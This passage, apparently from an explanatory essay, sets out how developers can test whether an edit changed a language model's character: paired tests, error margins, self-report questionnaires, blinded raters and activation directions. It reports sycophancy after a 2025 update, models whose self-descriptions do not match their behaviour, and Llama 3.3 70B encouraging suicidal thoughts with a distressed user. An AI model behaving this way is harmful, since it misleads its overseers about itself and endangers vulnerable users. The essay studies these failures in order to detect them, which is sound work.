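The evaluators missed the problem partly because many staff were using a different build of the tool from the public one. The tests Anthropic ran before adding the length limit found nothing wrong, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance. In mid-April, before the company had published its findings, Fortune (2026) reported that the head of Claude Code had explained the lower default as a response to user feedback. The lower default was only one of the three causes, and Fortune (2026) reported later that month that some users had told the company they felt "gaslit".

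This case concerned competence more than character, but the same thing can happen with personality. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a system prompt change to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. To find out what a value edit did, a developer therefore has to test the original and edited models with the same system prompt and settings, then test the product that users will get.

### A testing procedure

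These cases suggest a procedure for a developer who wants to know what an edit changed:

1. Before testing, list the traits that should change and those that should stay the same, and decide how large a difference would matter.
2. Run both versions on the same prompts, several times each.
3. Give both versions the same questionnaire about their present behaviour, in separate conversations from the tests.
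4. Compare each version's self-report with what it did.
5. Repeat the important tests inside long conversations.
6. Ask people to rate replies without telling them which version wrote them.

Developers can easily neglect to list the traits that should stay the same. For the April 2025 update, that list would have included sycophancy. Showing that a trait has stayed the same takes more data than many developers might expect. If both versions show a behaviour in 20% of replies, a test with 400 prompts per version has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it cannot rule out a 5-point change. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,400 prompts per version, which is impractical with patients but fairly cheap with models.

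The Decoder quotes an OpenAI developer as saying that a model's personality shifts with every training run because of random factors. A careful developer would therefore also retrain the old version on neutral examples, in the same way and for as long, as a control. If this copy becomes 4 points less agreeable too, the developer shouldn't attribute those 4 points to the edit's content.

Contreras offers a good example for the questionnaire. Each item came in a new conversation, and about half had reversed wording, so a chatbot that agreed with everything would not get a high score.

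Developers often use language models to score replies because human raters are slow and expensive. But the models' scores can depend on the wrong features. In Contreras's study, their ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters, who apparently cared more about whether the words were needed. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording could change which reply a scoring model rated as safer. An edit that made a model apologise more might therefore make it look safer. Blinded human ratings of a few hundred replies would help reveal such errors.

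Long conversations belong in the test because models can drift from their usual character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. Averages over a conversation can also hide the worst turns. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scripts, in which a 17-year-old talks about self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for recognising the crisis but scored only 3.6 on the second and third turns, when a good response would have mattered most.

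Even a thorough test can miss rare behaviour. If a new version encourages a delusion in one conversation in a thousand, there is a 67% chance that a test of 400 conversations will contain no example. At the same rate, 500 million weekly users having just one conversation each would produce half a million examples a week. Users' complaints are therefore worth collecting after release and turning into new test prompts.

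### A worked example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to stand by correct answers when users push back. The test has 400 prompts. In each, the model has given a correct answer and the user objects without offering a reason. The old version gives in 152 times (38%) and the new version 84 times (21%). The calculation is:

difference = 38 − 21 = 17 points

standard error = √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 400 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.2 points

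margin of error = 1.96 × 3.2 ≈ 6 points

The real reduction on prompts of this kind is therefore probably between 11 and 23 points. Because both versions answered the same prompts, the developer can also compare them prompt by prompt. If both gave in on 60 prompts, only the old version on 92 and only the new version on 24, the margin of error shrinks to about 5 points. The 24 prompts on which only the new version gave in are worth reading, in case they share a subject.

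When each version is asked 30 times how often it abandons a correct answer under pressure, the self-ratings of both versions average 1.8 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). If single ratings typically vary by half a point, the difference between the two averages is zero with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

The developer should conclude that the behaviour changed and the self-report did not reflect it. The old version's rating was already hard to reconcile with giving in 38% of the time. The 17-point change comes from counting replies, so the unchanged rating is no reason to doubt it. The unchanged rating also doesn't show that the new version is hiding anything, since training on arguments about facts need not change what a model writes about itself. When a patient reports no change and his wife reports a large one, a neurologist rarely has a count like this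 to consult.

The count doesn't show whether the new version has become better at telling good objections from bad ones or merely more stubborn. To find out, the developer needs to test both versions on another 400 prompts in which the model's answer is wrong and the user corrects it. If the old version accepts 90% of these corrections and the new version 89%, the edit did what it was meant to do. If the new version accepts only 71%, it has become harder to persuade whether or not the user is right.

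A change of character should also persist. The developer could test this by running 400 longer conversations with each version, in which the user objects five times. If the old version had given in 61% of the time by the fifth objection and the new version 58%, a difference of 3 points, give or take 7, the edit would mostly have made the model give in later. By Wilt and colleagues' definition of personality, a difference that fades so quickly would hardly count as a change of character.

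### What each pattern would justify

| Behavioural tests | Self-report | Users or blinded raters | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed in the same direction | Notice the change | The trait changed, and the self-report registered it in this case |
| Changed | Flat | Notice the change | The trait changed; the self-report is insensitive to it |
| Changed | Either | Notice nothing | The change is too small or too narrow to matter to people, or it appears only on prompts like those in the test |
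| Flat | Changed | Notice nothing | The edit probably changed only how the model describes itself |
| Flat | Either | Notice a change | The tests may have missed it, the settings may differ, or people may be reacting to the new name |

Agreement among all three is the best evidence if they are independent, but a model's self-report and the judgment of another language model may not be independent of each other.

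The fourth pattern is the most dangerous for a developer who relies on asking the model about its character. The new version describes itself as cautious and candid, as the developer hoped, but still behaves as it did before, much like the models that Han and colleagues told to be agreeable.

In the last pattern, the blinded raters can help separate the explanations. If they also notice a difference under identical settings, the tests don't cover something that changed. If the raters notice no difference but users of the finished product still complain, the developer should check the system prompt, the memory features and recent bugs. If the prompt and memory features are unchanged and no new bugs turn up, the complaint may reflect attachment to the old version, or a rare problem that the raters' sample did not include.

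### Reading traits from inside a model

Researchers can also look for traits in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows how this works for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The researchers collected altruistic and non-altruistic replies, recorded the activations for each and subtracted one average from the other:

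trait direction = average activation in replies that show the trait − average activation in replies that do not

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. A developer could give each version of the model the same prompts and measure how far its activations lie along such a direction. A shift after the edit would suggest that the trait had changed, whatever the model wrote about itself.

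*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to follow a model's character through a conversation. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and computed the direction in their activations that separates the models' ordinary assistant character from the average role. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to that character, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far while talking to a simulated user in distress that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range reduced the problem. A developer could use the same measure to check whether an edited model drifts sooner than the old one.

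A third method doesn't require choosing a trait in advance, which makes it useful for finding side effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the opening words of unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated the difference in its activations into words, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten. An AI agent with access to such results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

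However, these traces came from training on a single narrow subject, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of them. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes at once, so a method like this might have found much less there. A developer should not treat the absence of a trace as proof that nothing changed.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) raises the possibility that some trait directions capture only how a model expresses a trait, such as through cheerful wording, and not a pattern of behaviour. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the directions for the Big Five traits overlap, so an apparent change in agreeableness might be a change in extraversion. Lu and colleagues found that differences in persona accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflected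 the content and grammar of the replies.

These measures are not fully independent of the behavioural tests either. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, a language model judged which replies were altruistic, so any systematic error in its judgements became part of the direction. The edit may also have changed what a direction represents, so a developer should compute the direction separately for the model before and after the edit and check that the two still match.

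After those checks, an internal measure could help with the worked example. If the direction for sycophancy shifts along with the 17-point drop, the developer has somewhat more reason to expect the improvement on untested prompts. If it does not shift, the model may have learned only how to handle one kind of objection, and the next step is to test it with very different objections.
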